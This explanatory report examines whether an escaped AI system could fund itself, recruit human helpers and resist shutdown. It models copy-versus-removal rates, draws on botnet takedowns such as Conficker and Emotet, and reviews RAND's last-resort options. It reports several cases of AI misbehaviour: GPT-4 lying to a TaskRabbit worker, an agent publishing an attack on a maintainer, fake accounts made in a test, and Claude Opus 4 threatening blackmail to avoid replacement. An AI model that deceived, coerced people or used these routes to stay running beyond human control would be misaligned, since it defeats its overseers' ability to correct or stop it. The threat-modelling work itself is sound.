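Using cryptocurrency requires less permission. A wallet is essentially a secret key, which software can store as easily as a person can, and whoever has the key can spend the funds. Coinbase's x402 system, which also appeared in 2025, lets a program pay for an online service directly. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. An agent with a funded wallet could in principle buy data or computing from any seller that accepted such payments, without its own bank account.

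Other parties could still stop the money at several points. The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can freeze the coins at a particular address, and a 2025 US law requires regulated issuers to be able to comply with lawful orders to do so. Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, but exchanges that convert it into ordinary money usually identify their customers and can freeze their accounts, and suppliers can refuse the payment. Bitcoin transactions also appear on a public ledger, so investigators can follow funds between addresses even if they don't know who controls them.

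An agent's wallet is no safer than the machine that holds its key. The machine's owner can take the money if they find the key, and if the machine disappears with the only copy, nobody can spend the money again. Air and colleagues' agents copied a model and its harness from server to server, but a self-supporting system would also have to keep access to its money as it moved.

### A company with no members

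A company can own property, open accounts and sign contracts in its own name. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law might let software control a limited liability company (LLC) without any human owner. An LLC is a common and flexible form of business whose owners are called "members".

First, a person forms an LLC as its only member. The operating agreement, which is the members' contract with one another, can set almost any rules for running the business, so it could commit the company to act on a piece of software's decisions. The person then leaves. If the company continues to exist and its operating agreement remains in force, the software directs a legal person that has no members. Bayern argued that the software would get most of the practical benefits of legal personality by using the company's, not that it would become a legal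 person itself.

Bayern's theory is weakest on what happens after an LLC's last member leaves. Under a model LLC law that many states have used, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected the theory in 2018, arguing that LLC statutes do not let a company continue indefinitely with only software in control. Legislators wrote these laws for businesses with owners, and a court might well be reluctant to treat the lack of a rule about software as permission. No court appears to have settled the question.

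Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, found Bayern's theory plausible and was alarmed by it. In 2018 LoPucki argued that companies controlled by algorithms could be especially dangerous as criminals, because the threat of prison would not deter them. LoPucki also doubted that states would close the loophole, since they compete for the fees that companies pay to register. By then, Bayern and colleagues in Europe had looked for similar loopholes in German, Swiss and British law. They found American LLC law the most accommodating, though the other systems offered partial routes.

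Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI systems, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws prevent an AI system from claiming rights as a person, but they don't clearly rule out Bayern's argument, in which the company is the legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have addressed that argument more directly by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Even that bill might not cover a company whose human manager did whatever the software recommended.

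An LLC with one cooperative human member would raise none of these doubts about its existence. The member could sign for the bank account, answer the provider's questions and leave every business decision to the AI system. LoPucki's concern about deterrence would be weaker, because the authorities could prosecute the member. But the system would depend on that person, who could change the operating agreement, empty the account or dissolve the company.

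## Could an AI system get people to keep it running?

A company controlled by software still needs a person to sign its documents. A willing person could do much more than that, because many of the obstacles to renting machines and holding money are checks that only a person can pass.

| What the system lacks | What a helper could do | What the helper takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Rent a server, or run a copy at home | The bills, and responsibility for the account |
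| A way to hold money | Receive payments and pay suppliers | Taxes, and the risk of a frozen account |
| Legal standing | Sign contracts or own a company | Debts and lawsuits |
| A body | Install equipment or meet people | Time |
| Political protection | Campaign against a shutdown | Time, and perhaps reputation |

A helper could also download an open-weight model, though not a closed one.

How many helpers a system needs depends on what they provide. Eight H100s rent for about $19,800 a month, which 1,000 people could cover by paying $20 each. A single H100 would need 125 people paying that amount, or one well-off enthusiast. Preventing a government from banning a system would take far more supporters, though each could do less.

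People might help keep an AI system running because a conversation has persuaded them, because they have grown attached to the system, or because their organisation can't easily work without it. Researchers have measured persuasion in large trials. The evidence on attachment comes mostly from social media posts, and the claim about organisations still rests mainly on reasoning.

### Persuading strangers

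*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points on average, compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

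Size mattered less than one might expect. The results imply that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain only 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasiveness raised an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model small enough to fit on one accelerator is therefore not held back by a lack of persuasive ability.

Models have since been more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with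 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no remaining effect. A system that relied on persuasion alone would have to keep persuading the same people.

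How much an AI changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions by entering their name and email address on another website. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An agent looking for helpers might therefore do better by approaching people who already sympathise than by trying to change minds. Signing a petition is also a much smaller favour than paying for a server.

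All these participants had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

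The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site partway through, basic income never came up for 40% of its users.

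This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily turn its users into supporters without their noticing, but weaker evidence about whether open appeals would work. An agent that needs a server could ask for one, as charities ask for money, and could succeed even if almost everybody refused.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment to an AI system can last longer than the effect of one conversation, and it has already changed what companies do. In February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), users described grief and betrayal, and the company began restoring the feature within weeks.

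The largest case is GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back within days after protests under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect how committed users felt and can't be used to estimate how common the feeling was.

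OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It used their feedback to shape the personality of later models. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and this time it did not reverse the decision.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign for eight months and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, but this wave of protest failed even though a smaller one had succeeded earlier. By then most users had moved to newer models, and OpenAI had less to lose by refusing. The campaign had kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months.

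Most campaigners who wanted to save the model were asking OpenAI to keep running it, which would leave it dependent on its developer. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access and 46% asked it to explain itself or take responsibility. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes publishing the weights and archiving old versions. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has so far checked only part of the sorting against a human reader, so small differences between these figures mean little.

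OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025, so even 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people. If 1,000 of those people had each paid $20 a month, together they could have rented eight H100s. But they could not have run GPT-4o on them, because OpenAI never published its weights.

Neither Lai nor Wu investigated whether GPT-4o had encouraged the campaign, but such a campaign can arise without the model encouraging or planning it. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and people tend to defend things they like. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern.

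### Users who spread chatbot personas

Some users have worked to spread a chatbot's character rather than to save a model. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes a pattern that began spreading quickly on Reddit in April 2025. Users, mostly of GPT-4o, came to believe they had "awakened" a personality in the chatbot. They posted long statements on its behalf, founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts that brought out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Many saved descriptions of a persona so that it could continue on another company's model.

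CivAI's *Parasitic AI* puts the share of cases that led to such a project at about 30%, which is high given the work involved. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. One person found these cases by reading Reddit, so they can't show how often ordinary use leads to this. Lopez thought heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made it more likely, and that most cases did not involve psychosis.

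Lopez calls the personas parasitic when they harm the user. Several readers objected that the users, rather than the personas, have the agency. They argued that the chatbot reflects and amplifies what people bring to it, and that people who believe they are helping a conscious being are acting out of misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a user's good intentions don't settle whether the persona behaves like a parasite.

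Explaining the spread doesn't require settling that dispute. Suppose some personas happen to produce text that people like to share, and the shared text brings out similar personas in other chatbots. Those personas will become more common, as a chain letter does, whether or not anything intends it. But the shared text contains only a description of a character, a few pages at most, not the model's weights. A persona can therefore persist after its first model is gone, but it still depends entirely on other people's machines.

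Some people might go further. Lopez was alarmed by the phenomenon but still offered to archive personas for users who wanted to end an unhealthy relationship, and perhaps to run the personas together in a community if somebody funded it.

### When institutions depend on AI

An organisation may keep an AI system running because it depends on it, even if nobody there is fond of it. Barnett argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the visible downsides of restraining it will grow, even if the risks of carrying on are larger. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People who benefit from AI at work, in medicine or as a companion may also oppose restrictions. Barnett considers this dependence difficult to reverse.

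AI companies have their own reasons to resist restraint. Barnett expects them to lobby against it and thinks they may use their own systems to influence public opinion. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics, but considers this kind of influence easier to reverse than society's dependence on AI.

However, job losses or serious misuse could turn the public against AI. Governments could also make restraint less disruptive by halting development of more dangerous models while letting people keep using existing ones, as Barnett recommends.

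The argument applies to restraining AI in general and is weaker for any particular system. A hospital that depends on AI to schedule operations needs a model that can do the job, and may be able to change suppliers in weeks. An escaped copy would gain protection only if it were hard to replace, for example because it had built software that nobody else understood. Even then, the hospital's lawyers would probably object to an unauthorised supplier. Dependence is more likely to protect a lawful product whose developer regrets releasing it, since customers could press the company to keep selling it.

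### Moltbook

AI agents appeared to be organising in public on Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Over 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and screenshots of their posts spread around the world.

People were behind much of it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, notes that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, and that anyone with the right key could post as an agent. To separate the agents' own activity from their owners', Li used the timing of their posts. The standard software woke an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person giving orders would disturb the rhythm. The measure is:

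irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as under human influence, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is an imperfect guide to human involvement, because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals and an agent left alone may post irregularly when it finds nothing to answer. Li also found that promotional language and other signs of human involvement did not match the timing. But the site's 44-hour shutdown provided a separate check, because agents could not return until their owners set up new login credentials. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after the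 site reopened, compared with 36.9% overall. Three-quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous before the shutdown did not appear again in Li's data.

Attempts to start a movement among the agents also failed. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a post that asked every agent to repeat an invitation in all its future posts and save the request in its memory. Seven bots, posting at the same rate, produced most of the resulting activity, which faded when they stopped. The message spread one step at most. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which monitored agents on Moltbook for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found no clear sign that taking part in the site made them less safe.

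### Paying people and putting pressure on them

An agent with money can hire people without persuading them of its cause. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for errands and other physical jobs. A Wired reporter who offered services there found that the jobs mostly publicised AI companies, whose human staff were behind the agents. In 2023, GPT-4 told a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

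Hired workers can do physical tasks for an AI system, and perhaps sign documents, without knowing who their employer is. But they stop working when they are no longer paid, so a system that hires workers instead of finding supporters still has to earn an income.

People may give an AI system money or publicity for their own reasons. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, reviewed its posts and looked after its funds. Someone else then launched a cryptocurrency that the chatbot promoted, and the coin's market value briefly passed $1 billion. Anyone who held the coin had a financial reason to publicise the chatbot, even if they didn't care what happened to it.

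Agents have also put pressure on people who refused them something. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project required a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and published an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Its anonymous operator later denied ordering the attack and said they had supervised the agent very little, which outsiders can't confirm. But the operator had given the agent a personality file telling it to hold strong opinions and not back down. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments they had seen sided with the agent, but the project did not accept the code.

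The fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 created during the UK AI Security Institute's test also failed, because the maintainer they targeted refused. In both cases, the agent was trying to get code accepted, not to stay in operation. The AI's continued operation was at stake only in staged tests, such as one that Anthropic published in 2025. In that test, Claude Opus 4 learned that a fictional executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and in 96% of runs it threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately left it few other options. Threats are also a poor way to get lasting help, since the victim has a strong reason to tell somebody.

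### From influence to independence

Winning an argument is an early step towards getting help that lasts. The number of useful helpers is a product:

helpers = people reached × share who engage × share who agree × share who act × share who continue

Suppose an agent reaches a million people. If 1% talk to it, 20% of those agree with it, 1% of those make a significant sacrifice to help it, and half of those are still helping a year later, it ends up with ten helpers. These figures are invented. The persuasion trials measure only the middle steps, because the researchers supplied the audience and the actions they measured required a few minutes or less than a pound from participants.

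Ten helpers could be enough to host a small model. The trials report averages, but a system looking for hosts depends on rare people who may be nothing like the average participant. The persona cases are useful despite their weak numbers because they show that some people will spend months working on something a chatbot appears to ask for.

Having several hosts would also make a system less dependent on each one. If each of ten hosts has a 50% chance of no longer running the system after a year, independently of the others, the chance that all ten stop is about 0.1%. But their decisions would probably not be independent. A better model, a scandal or a new law could make many of them stop at once. Most of GPT-4o's users, for example, moved on when newer models became available.

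A host also has more control over the copy than the developer's customers had. The host can rewrite the copy's instructions, retrain it or use it to make money, and may regard all this as looking after it. Control of the system would have passed from the developer to the host.

### What developers and platforms can withdraw

A developer can limit users' attachment to a model while it is still in service. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had chosen. This became one of the campaigners' main complaints, and Wu found that a fifth of the posts with specific demands objected to such changes in the model's behaviour.

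How a company withdraws a model may affect how users react. Lai argues that taking away people's choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights, though posts alone can't prove the cause. OpenAI gave almost no warning before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and gave two weeks' notice the following January. It kept GPT-4o available through its API after retiring it from ChatGPT, so users with some technical skill could keep paying for a version of it. Wu reports that a few days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the later version that ChatGPT had used from the API.

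Platforms can remove an agent's audience. On Moltbook, four accounts produced about 32% of all comments, but their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. Reddit's moderators quickly shut down many posts by chatbot personas, but the personas' users founded their own communities in response. Retiring a model also doesn't remove the personas it helped to start. When Lopez tried a few of the shared prompts on GPT-5, about half still worked.

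## Could a system spread over many machines be shut down?

Whoever controls a machine can stop a copy running on it in seconds by suspending the account or unplugging the machine. To stop a thousand copies, responders have to find a thousand machines and get each owner or provider to act, while the remaining copies may be making more.

### Many copies, scarce machines

Guan and colleagues argue that their worm had no single point of control that could have been removed to stop it, and that fixing one flaw would have left it other ways in. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) likewise concludes that powerful AI systems in general have "no single plug to pull" because they run across many computers.

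The main counter-argument is that a capable model needs accelerators, most of which sit in large data centres belonging to a few companies. The owners would also want hijacked machines back. At the median rental price, eight hijacked H100s would cost their owner about $650 a day in lost rent, whereas the owner of an infected home router may lose nothing noticeable. If a copy runs on a rented machine, the provider can cut it off and use billing records to trace the customer.

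The hardware argument is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones, which can run on machines that nobody keeps track of. Responders can eliminate even a system with no central point if they remove copies faster than the remaining copies can replace them.

### The race between copying and removal

Suppose each running copy makes b new copies a day on average, and responders remove a fraction of the running copies at a rate of d a day. The average copy then lasts 1/d days, and:

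number of copies after t days = starting number × e^((b − d) × t)

The number grows only if b is greater than d, in which case:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (b − d)

If each copy makes a new one every four days, b is 0.25. If copies last ten days on average, d is 0.1, and the number of copies doubles every 0.693 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 4.6 days. If they last three days on average, d is about 0.33, and the copies die out.

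| Mean life of a copy | Trend | 100 copies become, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Doubles every 4.6 days | About 9,000 |
| 4 days | Steady | 100 |
| 3 days | Halves every 8.3 days | About 8 |
| 1 day | Halves every 22 hours | None |

Removal therefore has to be fast, but it doesn't have to be complete at once. In the three-day case, responders remove only about 28% of the running copies each day, and the number of copies still falls, though going from 10,000 copies to one would take about 110 days. A single large sweep is not enough if removal is otherwise too slow. If responders removed 90% of the copies in the ten-day case and then went back to their old pace, the number of copies would recover in about 15 days.

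Nobody knows what b would be outside a laboratory. The fastest tests give high values, but in both of them the researchers had supplied the vulnerable machines. Air and colleagues' agents needed about 54 minutes per hop, so a copy that always had another target ready could make about 27 copies a day, and responders would have less than an hour to remove each one. Guan and colleagues' worm spread to about 20 machines in a week with nobody removing it. If it grew steadily at that pace, it would double every 1.6 days, and responders would need to bring the mean life of a copy below about 2.3 days. On the open internet, b probably depends mostly on how often a copy can find a suitable machine. Anthropic's researchers expected small models on household devices to need a day or more per copy.

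The formula leaves out several factors, some of which favour responders. Growth slows as suitable machines run out. Owners can also make b smaller by installing security updates and dividing their networks into isolated parts. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them. Chance also matters while there are few copies. If copies multiply and disappear independently at the ten-day rates, a single copy's line has a 40% chance of dying out, but the chance that the lines of ten copies all die out is only about 0.01%.

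The formula also omits factors that favour the copies. It assumes that removals rise in step with the number of copies, but a response team has limited staff. If the team can remove 1,000 copies a day and each copy makes a new one every four days, the team falls behind once there are more than 4,000 copies, which is a strong reason to act early. The formula also treats all copies alike, although some will be on machines whose owners clean up within hours and others on machines that everyone has forgotten. It counts only running copies, so it leaves out stored weights files, which could start the process again.

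### Conficker: contained but never cleaned up

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, is the best-studied case of self-spreading software that was slow to remove. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009.

Each day, infected computers looked for instructions at 250 new internet addresses. In late January, Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that administer internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. The group worked out what the addresses would be and registered or blocked them before the attackers could use them. Small mistakes on two occasions in March let the attackers update some of the machines, but the group otherwise mostly succeeded in cutting the network off from its owners. In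 2011, the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people linked to a $72 million fake-antivirus business that had used the network.

Cutting the network off did not clean the infected machines. In a later review, the group counted more than five million still infected and named clean-up as its top failure. Nearly a million were still infected six years after the cut-off. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Clean-up even seemed slower than the replacement of old Windows XP machines.

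The median decline in Conficker infections was 37% a year, according to a passage of the study quoted by pewpewpew (2015) in the forum thread *vintage botnets*. That corresponds to a mean life of just over two years. Removal at this pace would be useless against an AI copy that reproduced every four days. It was enough for Conficker because nobody was directing the remaining machines.

Counting infected computers was also hard. The team that monitored Conficker's traffic recorded 223 million internet addresses in 2009, but one infected computer can appear under many addresses, and such counts can be off by a factor of ten within days. Without a reliable count of copies, responders can't tell whether d is larger than b.

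### Emotet: a takedown, and a return

Police had more power against Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to one another. It spread through emails with malicious attachments. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including over 45,000 in the United States.

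In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over Emotet's servers after what DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) describes as a two-year investigation. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) puts the number of servers at several hundred, spread around the world. Police in each country worked with prosecutors and courts to act on the servers in their own jurisdiction. The authorities replaced Emotet's software on the servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals but did not remove any other malicious software that Emotet had installed. The FBI also alerted more than 20 American hosting companies, and its staff abroad notified authorities in more than 50 countries.

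Police had also set their file to uninstall Emotet from the computers on 25 April. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021) reported that roughly one million computers received the file. Emotet returned in November, almost ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported that another criminal network, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

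Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022), by researchers at a telecommunications company, counted about 130,000 newly infected computers in 179 countries by March 2022. That was far below the old total, so the operation against Emotet had done lasting damage. But the people who knew how to restart it were still there after nearly every copy had been removed. An escaped open-weight model would pose the same problem on a larger scale, since anyone with the file and a harness could restart it.

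### Mirai, Mozi and networks without a centre

Mirai infected cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports that it controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices at its peak. In one attack, it directed 1.1 trillion bits of traffic a second at a target. Its three creators pleaded guilty in an American court in December 2017, but one of them had already published the source code, and prosecuting them couldn't withdraw it. Other people built their own versions, and researchers followed the variants over six years.

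Mozi, which appeared in 2019, is closer to what people fear from AI because it has no central server. Each infected device carries the malicious program and passes it on to others. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that shut the program down. Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years later, although many people had described the shutdown as a complete takedown. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. These figures show that a network can last for years with no one maintaining it, but they come from different teams using different methods, so they don't show exactly how much the shutdown achieved.

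| Software | Scale | Who acted, and when | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions of computers | An industry group, about two months after the worm appeared | Nearly a million infected computers after six years |
| Mirai | 200,000 to 300,000 devices at its peak | American prosecutors, about a year after the main attacks | The code, and many variants |
| Emotet | About 1.6 million computers in under ten months | Police and courts in eight countries, after two years' work | The operators, who returned within ten months |
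| Mozi | Up to 1.5 million devices in total | Unknown, about four years after it appeared | About 12,500 infected devices a day |

These cases probably overstate how long a large AI model could last. The surviving infections are on old computers and cheap devices, where they cost their owners almost nothing. Copies of a model on expensive accelerators, which owners watch closely, should not last nearly as long as Conficker infections.

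The botnet cases may also understate the difficulty. Responders beat Conficker and Emotet by cutting off the people giving orders, after which the infected machines could do little harm. A complete AI copy has no distant operator to cut off, because the model that decides what to do runs on the same machine. Responders would have to stop every copy, and the similar task of removing Conficker from infected machines went badly. A device that holds only a harness is an exception, because it stops working once it can't reach a model.

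### RAND's last resorts

If ordinary removal failed, a government might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI systems sent to fight the rogue one. It assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It covers only technical measures with worldwide reach that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

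A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics. Strong effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, by Vermeer's estimate, so the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

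Even then, the result would be uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be better protected than the power grid and hospitals that people need. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the conditions this option requires are extremely unlikely to all be met, and that cutting power to the machines would be better where authorities know which ones to target.

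Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but still very harmful to banking, public safety, traffic control and military operations. One approach is to get the largest networks to stop directing traffic. Most of them are probably outside the United States, so Washington would need control over many foreign companies at once. Another is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical, because twelve organisations run the system's 13 root servers and nine of them are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses without the system.

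Crews could also physically disconnect the internet. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would carry some of the remaining traffic.

None of these measures would delete any copies. In the growth formula, an internet shutdown reduces b but does not directly increase d, and it makes removal harder because responders also use the internet to coordinate. The shutdown would have to last until responders had cleaned the machines by other means, which could take a long time if the model were already running on thousands of them.

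The remaining option is to use software to take computing power from the rogue AI or remove it from machines. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread and use up computing power before the rogue AI could use it, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and remove the rogue AI's copies. The hunter might have a large advantage, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But to beat a capable opponent, the hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still speculative.

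Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention and advance planning matter most. This is persuasive for that scenario but offers little guidance on smaller escapes. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, while calling them likely critical parts of any overall strategy. If a few hundred copies were running on rented accelerators, those measures and a list of account numbers would be far more useful than any of the three drastic options.

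### Could anyone reverse a release?

Barnett grades 15 developments by how easily governments could undo them, as "reversible", "difficult" or "almost impossible", and puts the release of autonomous AI models in the last group. Barnett argues that such a system could acquire computing power, copy itself and adapt to attempts to shut it down, and that even the measures Vermeer examined might fail, for instance because some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

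Nobody has tried to recall such a system, so the rating is one researcher's judgement, and it concerns removing every copy. Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. The world might tolerate a leftover population of those, as it does with Conficker, because they would do little damage. A system that could cause a catastrophe from a few machines would have to be removed completely, since even the last 1% of copies could be dangerous.

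Shutting down such a system would be difficult in large part because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett and two colleagues, notes that once dangerous systems exist, governance has to focus on inference, and measures aimed at training become less relevant. They expect that governments would then have to supervise even small clusters of chips, which may be prohibitively difficult.

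Changes to the chips might make a shutdown easier. Barnett suggests that governments require new chips to report their location securely before they will work. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that need a valid licence to operate, so that an authority could stop them by withholding it. According to Axios, versions of this technology already exist but would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate. The proposals would also take years to have much effect, because existing chips without such controls would keep running. Still, they could move shutting down large models from "almost impossible" towards "difficult", though they would help much less with small models on ordinary computers.

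### Who would be in charge?

Authority to shut down an escaped system would be divided among those who control its machines. A developer can act alone on its own computers, and a cloud provider on its own service. Shutting down a copy anywhere else requires the owner's consent or a legal order, usually from a court in the country where the machine is. Since 2016, American judges have been able to issue one warrant covering hacked computers in many districts. Such a warrant suits hijacked machines better than copies whose hosts have agreed to run them, or that belong to a paying customer. If the machine's owner has agreed to run the model, the authorities must first show that running it is unlawful or dangerous enough to justify an order.

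The division matters most at the start, when nobody knows what has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread around the world.

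Participants' preferred responses depended on who they thought was to blame, and were often incompatible. Many wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was. In every run, participants wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before such a crisis. They also identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of vital services.

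Participants found no ready plan for shutting down selected systems. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or how to arrange one with the companies that owned the equipment. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed. Many noted that most experts worked at private companies, so the government might need to work with AI labs to understand its opponent.

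An exercise like this reveals gaps in planning, but it can't show how likely the scenario is or which response would work. The participants also weren't a typical crisis team, since only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Companies have more concrete plans for their own systems. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

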